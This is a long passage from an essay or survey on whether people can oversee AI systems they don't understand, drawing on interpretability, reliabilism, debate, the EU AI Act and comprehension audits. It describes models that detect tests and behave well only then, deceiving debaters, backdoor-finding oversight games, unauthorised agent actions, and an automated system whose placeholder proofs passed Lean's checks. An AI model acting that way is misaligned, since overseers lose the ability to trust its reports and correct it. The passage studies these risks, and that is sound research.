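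Smith and colleagues warn against judging a dictionary by the average score of its features, because this gives no extra weight to features that are active all the time. Suppose that 99 features are perfectly clear but each is active at only one token in a thousand, while one feature that nobody can interpret is active at every token. The average score is 99%, which would suggest that the network is almost completely explained. If each feature is weighted by how often it is active, the score falls to 0.099 ÷ 1.099, or about 9%.

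Whether a person understands a network that an AI system has studied depends on what she learns from the study. If an automated researcher had discovered how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin and explained it as described above, a reader could predict the effect of putting in the features for California. She would understand that answer as well as if she had found the explanation herself, just as students can understand a theorem that somebody else proved. If she learned only that the system had examined 30 million features and found nothing dangerous, she couldn't work out what would change the model's behaviour, so she wouldn't understand how it works.

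A good test of an engineer's understanding is whether she can answer questions that the report doesn't cover. Many useful reports will give her only partial understanding. She might understand the three mechanisms that matter for her product but rely on the automated researcher's claim that the rest are irrelevant. Her confidence that there isn't a dangerous fourth would then depend on a system that may itself be a network nobody has explained.

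### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes far less work than tracing features. The text may also show some of the intermediate steps in a calculation, because a model has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token and has to continue longer calculations over several tokens.

A model can do short pieces of reasoning without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing "Texas", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic while copying a sentence about a painting. A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Because written reasoning is itself part of the model's output, training can change it without changing how the model reaches an answer.

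But some evidence suggests that what models would say if asked is connected with how they reason. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens, and suppressing the patterns that training had added largely undid the improvement. In this experiment, at least, the same patterns affected both what the model would say about its reasons and what it did.

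This connection may not last as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that written reasoning was less informative in its GPT-6 Astra model than in earlier models. Developers have some influence over this through how they train models, but a method that makes a model more capable may also leave less of its reasoning in the text.

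## Checking and relying on a system without understanding it

If AI systems become harder to interpret, people will have to supervise some that they don't understand. People already depend on many things they don't understand, such as calculators and surgeons. They can rely on a source because it is usually right, or check a particular answer themselves. This counts against the oversight premise, that people must understand a system's internal dynamics to oversee it.

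### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two kinds of opacity for an agent X:

- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if X lacks knowledge, at t, of some epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

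Whether either definition applies depends on the knower. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down, and a machine might be able to follow a calculation that no person could.

As Humphreys describes it, essential opacity depends partly on speed, though it sounds like a structural limit because it comes from the knower's nature. He attributes it to most processes in computational science because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes a 2004 book in which Humphreys wrote that such a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. By that standard, a language model is transparent to the person with the pencil in the earlier example, who could check its calculations without understanding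 it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat a process as an argument whose steps justify its result. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time she has. Researchers with a network's file have access to every step but can't survey them. Durán and Formanek accept that people can't survey most simulations, but they argue that it can still be reasonable to believe the results.

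### Reliability without transparency

*Beyond transparency* (2025) distinguishes internal from external reasons to believe an algorithm's result. If a program searches a database of linked facts and picks out the drug baricitinib, someone who can trace how it did so has an internal reason to believe the result. An external reason is evidence that the program is reliable, whatever its steps were.

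Durán and Formanek call their external account computational reliabilism. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. For computers, the principle is:

If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

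A simulation is reliable if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources. Engineers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also check that differently built models agree, look at the program's past successes and failures, or ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion a rather weak source on its own. Their example of comparing models is a pair of epidemic simulations, one representing individual members of the Italian population and the other representing linked groups of people. If such different designs agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

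Language models fit this account less well than simulations do. Programmers can compare a simulation with its equations, but nobody has written down what each part of a language model should compute. Agreement between several language models is also weaker evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. That leaves validation and past performance as the main grounds for relying on a language model.

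Evidence that a system is reliable must itself be reliable. If one AI model grades another, for instance, somebody needs a reason to trust the grader. Durán and Formanek mention a simulation whose results are useless if the program that supplies its starting positions doesn't make them random. They therefore require reasons for trusting each test, but admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

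### When a track record stops being a guide

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Engineers had reused a module that converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The module worked as it always had, but Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, and its velocity exceeded the limit.

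Humphreys argues that a single error can be serious enough that a system no longer counts as reliable, even if the error hardly changes the error rate. In replying to this objection, Durán uses the toy example of a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at a crime scene.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose that a system makes no serious errors in 1,000 tests. If its true rate of serious errors were 0.3%, it would still have a 5% chance of passing them all:

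0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the tests don't rule out a serious error rate of nearly 0.3%, which would be almost 3,000 serious errors in a million daily requests. Even this calculation assumes that the requests resemble the tests.

Durán replies that serious errors show that the evidence of reliability was bad, not that relying on such evidence is a mistake. The evidence may hold only in some conditions, and so fail when, for example, a face-recognition program is used on people in surgical masks. It may be the wrong kind of evidence. One network reportedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, but it had no connection to any theory of crime. Or some evidence may be missing. Software called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug user because nobody had considered that her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. If an error might be a random fault, Durán suggests running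 the program again under similar conditions and treating a repeated error as systematic. A reviewer objected that nobody can rerun a rocket launch, and Durán classes the Ariane 5 failure as a case of the wrong kind of evidence instead.

This explains the accidents well, but mostly after they have happened. To know in advance that masks will matter, an engineer needs to know that the program relies on the lower half of the face. With that small piece of understanding, she can predict where the program's record will stop applying. People can rely on a system without fully understanding its internal dynamics, but the less they know about what its success depends on, the less safely they can use it in new conditions.

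A system that can recognise tests creates a worse problem. An AI system could behave well only when it detected a test, which Ariane 5's software did not do, and so build up a perfect record that was evidence only of how it behaves in tests. This is plausible because the Jacobian lens has revealed words such as "fake" inside models during behavioural tests. Evaluators can check a random sample of real work, chosen after the system has finished it, so the system can't tell which tasks will be checked. But this reveals harm only after it has occurred, and the evaluators must be able to recognise a bad answer.

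### Depending on experts

Most of what any person believes depends on other people's evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that relying on such evidence is rational even for someone who couldn't follow it. He believes that relativity is correct, though he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books that support it. But he has good reason to believe that physicists have good reasons for accepting it. If he insisted on thinking everything through for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

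Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 paper on charmed particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then analysed it, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 involving charm. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper was arrived at, and none could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it.

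Two of his conditions are hard to meet with AI. He says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If only an AI system has gone through the evidence, the chain ends with the system. He also allows a layman to reject an expert who is biased or lying. Bias and lying matter less among experts, because colleagues can test one another's arguments and will discover the problem. A system that was better than every human expert would have no human colleagues able to test its arguments in this way. Other AI systems might be able to, if people had some reason to think that they wouldn't share its faults or hide them.

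### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Knowing that something is true is easier to share than understanding why. *Group Understanding* discusses a case from Edward Hutchins's research on navigation, in which the crew of the USS Palau brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, though no one on the bridge knew everything needed to do it. On a deflationary view, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, whereas on an inflationary view, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether most or all of its members understand.

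The inflationary view has trouble explaining how a group could grasp a connection that none of its members grasps. Someone who understands why a glass broke must grasp how the relevant facts about glass and tiled floors are connected, as well as know the facts themselves. If no member grasps the connection, it is hard to see what else could. *Group Understanding* proposes that a group grasps a connection when its members depend on one another in the right way. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, is more sceptical about group minds in general. He argues that a group's solving a problem shows only that several individuals brought about the result, even if none of them could have done it alone.

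For oversight, it may not matter much who is right. A useful test is whether an engineer could ask the group a new question and get a correct answer with reasons. A hospital team can often give one, because each specialist knows what to ask the others. The fifty thousand people who each read a small share of a network's weights would have every number between them, but they couldn't answer the engineer because nobody would know which of the others' numbers mattered to the question.

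### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued for decades over whether to accept proofs that nobody can check by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite set of cases. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check the cases, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken write that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

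In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier describes a simpler version, from 1995, of the computer proof of the four-color theorem. It uses 633 map fragments, and the largest 137 require checking about 20 million cases each. A person who checked one case a second without stopping would need about 87 years for those 137 alone.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. To accept the part done by computer, she also needs evidence from experience that computers are reliable, much as physicists rely on evidence from experience. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon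 so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. In his view, an appeal to a computer is also an appeal to authority, and is better than "Simon says" only if people have strong evidence that the computer is reliable.

But surveyable proofs can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake for ten years. Even when a proof is short enough to survey, people can learn little from it. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson mentions a computer's 1996 solution to a problem in algebra called the Robbins conjecture. It filled half a page, but its substitutions were so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. Other computer proofs are much longer, and one from 2016 took up 200 terabytes.

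### What a proof checker certifies

Gonthier made the four-colour proof less dependent on trusting a computer program written for that theorem. Running a program several times doesn't reveal a programmer's mistake, because the mistake is there every time. He therefore wrote a formal proof, in which every logical step is explicit and a separate program, the checker, can test each one. In 2000, he proved that part of the code met its specification, but the specification itself could still have been wrong, so he formalised the whole theorem, finishing in 2005. People still have to trust the checker, but they have much better evidence that it works than they would for a program written for one theorem, because they have used it on many other proofs.

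Proof checkers now matter much more, because AI systems can write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Assuming a specialist needs a week to check each manuscript, one person would take about 15 working years to check them all.

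Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the statement means what its English summary says. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2 and therefore no exceptions. A careless summary could present this as a discovery about primes. The same problem can be much harder to notice in a theorem with twenty conditions that contradict one another.

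*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise an AI result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. One team then had an automated system translate it into Lean. Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. A second team completed a formalisation by assuming the two deepest results without proof. A reader of the second version can see these assumptions, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the file might not notice them.

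So a checker reduces how much a person has to understand, but doesn't remove the need for understanding. A mathematician no longer has to follow thousands of steps, but she still has to read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and she may not learn why the theorem is true. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Gonthier reports that making every step explicit forced him to find simplifications and some new mathematics, so writing a formal proof can also increase a person's understanding.

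Park wants AI systems to support their most important claims in a form that machines can check. He admits that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or prove the wrong thing. Most claims that overseers care about also have no agreed formal version. Engineers can state precisely that a program never divides by zero, but nobody has found an equally precise way to state that a system won't harm people.

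### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Computer scientists have shown that people can sometimes use a series of questions and answers, called an interactive proof, to check a claim they could never have worked out themselves.

Suppose that Anna tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. The balls look identical to him. He holds one in each hand, shows them to her, and puts them behind his back. He then tosses a coin where she can't see it, swaps the balls if it lands heads, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Anna can always tell. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and is right half the time. The probability that a cheat gets through 20 rounds is

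(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he has no idea how either colour looks and knows nothing about Anna's eyes.

The test works only if Anna cannot see the coin or predict how it lands, and the balls match in every way except colour. A scratch on one ball would let her pass without seeing any difference in colour. Ben learns only that she can tell the balls apart, so he has to rule out ways of doing so other than by colour.

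The example also bears on the closure argument. Ben can check a claim that depends on an experience Anna has and he lacks, because the claim has a consequence he can observe. This method would fail for an AI system's concept that had no consequences people could observe, but it is unclear how such a concept could matter to their safety.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that this method lets a verifier with limited time check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. For example, the verifier can check whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. This works even if the prover is far more powerful than the verifier and lies. But the verifier's questions rely on turning the claim into exact algebra, and nobody knows how to do that with a claim such as "this medical advice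 is sound".

### Debate between AI systems

Debate is an attempt to get a similar advantage for questions in ordinary language. It is a form of scalable oversight, in which an overseer supervises a system that is better at the task than the overseer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each system gets a reward only for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

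A long sum shows how this could help a judge. Suppose a file contains a million numbers and the judge has time to add only a few at a time. The first debater states a total and gives ten subtotals, each covering 100,000 numbers. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, and the second debater points to it. The first debater then splits that subtotal into ten, and they repeat the process until, after six rounds, they reach a single number, which the judge looks up. With six short sums and one lookup, the judge will catch a false total if the second debater always picks a false part. If the total is right, an honest first debater can defend any part the opponent picks.

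Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle the same large class of questions that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. A judge who read a single argument could settle only the questions with proofs short enough to check, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

The result depends on the debaters competing, since two that colluded could agree on a false answer. The judge also has to get the last, small question right and not favor the more charming debater. Finally, the original question has to break down into parts that end in something the judge can check. A question about a file of numbers does, but a forecast of a policy's effects in ten years may not.

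### Arguments too tangled to judge

The sum also assumed that the second debater could find the false part. After experiments in which people debated questions, many of them about physics, Barnes and Christiano described what happens when nobody can find it, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater could make a long argument that contained a mistake, without necessarily knowing where it was. The honest debater could be sure that the conclusion was false but unable to say which step was wrong. A judge can't tell such an argument from a good one, because in both cases the opponent fails to point out a mistake.

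*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each one is true instead of having to identify a false one. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, all of them essential, and that one is false but neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, an opponent who picks a step at random finds the mistake once in a hundred debates. Under the new ones, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

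0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The prover can't gain by challenging any of these numbers, because she doesn't know which step is false either. The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the verdict. The 100-step argument isn't stable. If every step had a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 99% chance, so a difference of one percentage point per step can change whether the argument is believable. An honest prover would have to find an argument with fewer essential steps or several independent lines of support. Nobody knows how often the important questions about AI have arguments like that. The theorem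 also assumes ideal players, so it can't show how closely trained models would follow the rules.

### What the experiments found

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the first experiments on debate simple, using pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole picture claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a simple network. The judge identified 88.9% of digits correctly when the programs chose the six pixels it saw, compared with 59.4% when the six were chosen at random.

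Later studies asked judges about stories they weren't allowed to read, while the debaters could quote from the text. The title of a 2022 paper by Parrish and colleagues, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gives its result. Longer debates had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate in front of human judges, who chose the right answer 84% of the time, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

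These judges lacked information rather than ability. They could understand a quotation from the hidden story once they saw it, but a judge who can't follow advanced mathematics gains little from seeing a page of it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in which a weak model judging stronger ones could see all the material. Debate did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. This result is more relevant than the gains on hidden stories because debate is meant for overseers who are less able than the systems they oversee.

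Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other to catch it. The researchers rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about 1 point in 11 games. They then calculated the best results for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one in turn. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

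| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| A wargame | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. Nesting makes each step smaller, but every step has to work. If each of ten steps had a 90% chance of success, the whole chain would have a 35% chance.

The overseers in these games were AI models and the four contests were artificial, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts of how well people would supervise real systems. The results are still evidence against the strict form of the oversight premise, because the weaker side sometimes won by judging what its opponent said or produced, without examining its weights or activations. But even in the game where overseers did best, they failed about half the time, so this kind of oversight is no substitute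 for being able to look inside the system and see that it was lying.

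## What human overseers need to understand

Besides judging whether an answer is right, overseers approve actions, stop systems that go wrong and correct mistakes. The oversight premise would be true in practice only if people had to understand a system's internal dynamics to do these jobs.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something has to be done and enough control to do it. One of their examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability. A doctor who oversees the tool might know any of these things about it:

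- its goals and limits, such as which kinds of scan its developers tested it on
- what it is doing now, such as which scans it has flagged this morning
- why it produced a result, such as which region of a scan looked suspicious
- its internal computation, which turns an image into a probability

Stopping the tool takes the least knowledge. If it suddenly reports bleeding in every scan, the doctor can switch it off without knowing the cause. She needs to know what its normal output looks like and what will happen once it is off. Radiologists can go back to reading scans unaided, but a system landing an aircraft can't safely stop halfway. She also has to notice the problem in time. In 2026, developers learned of some unauthorised actions by their AI agents only weeks later.

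Before she approves a diagnosis, the doctor needs to know what treatment it will lead to and whether the scan is within the tool's limits. She doesn't need the tool to explain its result if she can see the bleeding herself. Otherwise, she has to rely on the tool's track record or on a reason she can assess. But Liu and Xu warn that developers of complex systems often supply more explanation than people can process, and that overseers may then give up and follow the AI's advice blindly.

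A doctor needs medical knowledge to correct an AI tool's wrong diagnosis. To keep the tool from repeating the mistake, someone has to find the cause, but they may not need to examine the network's weights. If the tool misses bleeding only in scans from a new machine, staff can discover this by comparing its results across machines, and developers can retrain it on scans from the new one.

Comparisons like this would fail for a system that behaved well only when it detected a test. Its overseers would have to look inside it, or make sure it couldn't do serious harm whatever it was trying to do. But people can stop a system, and do much of the everyday work of approving and correcting what it does, without understanding how it works inside. The claim that overseers need that understanding is most plausible for systems that might deceive them.

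### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires some understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in areas such as education and the administration of justice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do:

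- understand the system's capacities and limits
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

None of these mentions internal computation. The Act requires overseers to be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as quoted in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They must interpret its output taking into account the interpretation tools available, so the law doesn't demand explanations that nobody knows how to produce. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, points out that the law doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough.

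*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to override the system, so having someone present without that power doesn't satisfy it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that someone who has to click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgement, isn't an overseer. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore covers what information the overseer receives in each case.

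These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as education, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Even then, many AI agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents don't automatically count as high-risk, and they argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because they are meant to work largely on their own. It is also hard to state the limits of a general-purpose agent because, unlike a tool that only reads brain scans, it may turn out to have abilities that its developers neither programmed nor expected.

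### More than people can read

Overseers can also fail when nothing they check is difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what happens when an agent repeatedly asks a user for approval. To judge one request properly, the user has to remember the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions, know its current state, and foresee what the next action could lead to. After many requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users could probably understand most of the agent's steps if they had time to examine them.

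Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use users' approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then check even less. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't measured it.

Bodkin and colleagues did measure how much people comment on one another's code. They studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, and counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines in the changes that a person had reviewed:

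| Period and type of change | Comments per thousand lines | Compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3.96 | 100% |
| June 2026, no AI use detected | 1.82 | 46% |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 1.44 | 36% |

By the study's monthly figures, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but the changes they reviewed contained nearly five times as many lines. Some of the growth came from new projects. The share of changes that got any human review held up better. It stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use and was about 70% for those with it. For 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about half to a fifth, though it fell much less in projects that were active throughout the period.

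Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understand less. The line count includes machine-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and AI reviewers may catch faults that a person would once have pointed out. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling rate as a reason to investigate.

They also quote people at leading AI companies. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

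Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support their case, so the remarks don't show how common the experience is. But all three people describe losing track or no longer reading, and none says the code has become too hard for a person to understand.

### The skill to supervise

Overseers need the skill to judge what they read as well as the time to read it, and automation can erode that skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators' skills and awareness of the situation decline as a system becomes more capable, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most.

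Bainbridge wrote about operators who lose a skill, while Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people acquire a new one when working with AI's help. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. About half, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

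According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs to catch a machine's mistakes. The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them by themselves.

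How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores were between 65% and 86% for the three patterns in which people did more of the thinking, for example by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% for the other three. But the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Each group was also small.

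The experiment was short and used a chatbot that is now old, so it doesn't show what years of working with agents would do. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown that AI is eroding how people form skills across a whole population. Companies' records show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether those people could do them alone.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers take regular breaks and practise their work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This tests attention directly, though it also gives employers another way to monitor their staff.

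### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that people must keep to oversee an AI system that does it. Programmers would need to be able to reason about how a program could fail, but not to memorise syntax. Doctors would need to be able to list possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to call for help, even if they relied on AI to diagnose patients. The threshold concerns the task, so it doesn't require knowledge of a network's weights.

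Paying attention would not be enough to stay above the threshold. An alert operator may notice a fault at once and still not know which assumption has failed or what to do. Lin and colleagues believe that users gradually lose understanding without noticing while a system works well, because the system makes up for what they have forgotten. Oversight then collapses abruptly when something unusual happens. A more accurate system doesn't remove this danger, since it gives people fewer failures to learn from. Lin and colleagues therefore want people to remain able to verify results, with tools that keep users reasoning and institutions that support both.

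Nobody has located this threshold, and Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram rather than data. For any one fault, a sharp line may separate operators who can recover in time from those who can't, but some faults are harder than others. An operator whose understanding slowly declined would probably lose the ability to handle the hardest faults first and the easy ones much later, so her overall success rate could fall gradually. Setting a minimum level of understanding would then mean deciding how much risk to accept.

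It is also unclear how much understanding the threshold requires. Lin and colleagues say that overseers don't have to reconstruct all of a system's reasoning. Yet they call transparency "performative" if an operator can read the system's rationale but couldn't work it out again under pressure. That standard comes close to restoring the oversight premise, because it would mean that nobody could oversee a system that found solutions beyond human ability, even if people could check those solutions with a proof checker.

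### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues note that the threshold comes without a procedure for applying it at a leading AI company or a binding rule about what happens when people fall below it. They propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of the company's research, such as a change to how it trains a model, and studies it. The auditor then calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, where they have to explain the work without help from AI. They don't each have to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer for every important aspect. The audits set three levels:

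| Level | What it covers | What auditors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team did the work | Thorough understanding |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of a model's behaviour | No more than is usual in the industry |

If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit can lose permission to release anything.

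In one of their fictional examples, a program trains several versions of a model and automatically passes along the one with the best score. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores training runs that end early. The auditor asks to see this in the code, but the code actually gives these runs the median score of the completed runs on any test they missed. An unfinished run could therefore win partly because of scores on tests it never took. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change.

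If auditors choose work at random and a share f of it would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But finding one failure doesn't reveal the others. If 50 out of 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 90 random audits would find only four or five of them on average.

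Teams might cram for an audit, so Bodkin and colleagues want short notice and follow-up questions. They try to prevent scapegoating by having the team answer together and forbidding retaliation. Auditors who rely on the company for money or access are harder to keep independent, and competition could push companies to weaken the audits. No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150 hours.

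The audits are feasible because they require little understanding of model internals. But a team that understood its code perfectly could pass even if its model had learned to deceive people. The audits would help a company keep track of what its staff have built, which is a different problem from understanding what training has produced.

### Knowing what one does not understand

Somebody also has to decide whether to release a system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety report is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because AI can write a coherent report and tight deadlines leave less time for scrutiny.

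Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to write a Personal Understanding Statement, which argues that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the case for the system's safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing it that way. Decision-makers have to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions about it, challenge it and revise it. A supporting document identifies simplifications and argues that they are true enough for the decision, an idea taken from Elgin.

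They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a system from someone who only talks about it fluently.

The statement also has to include what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues conclude that an inability to understand highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand". Suppose an agent occasionally ignores its instructions and nobody can explain why. A manager who knows this can block its release or limit it to work that people can undo, while one who assumes somebody else understands the problem may let the agent handle the company's payments.
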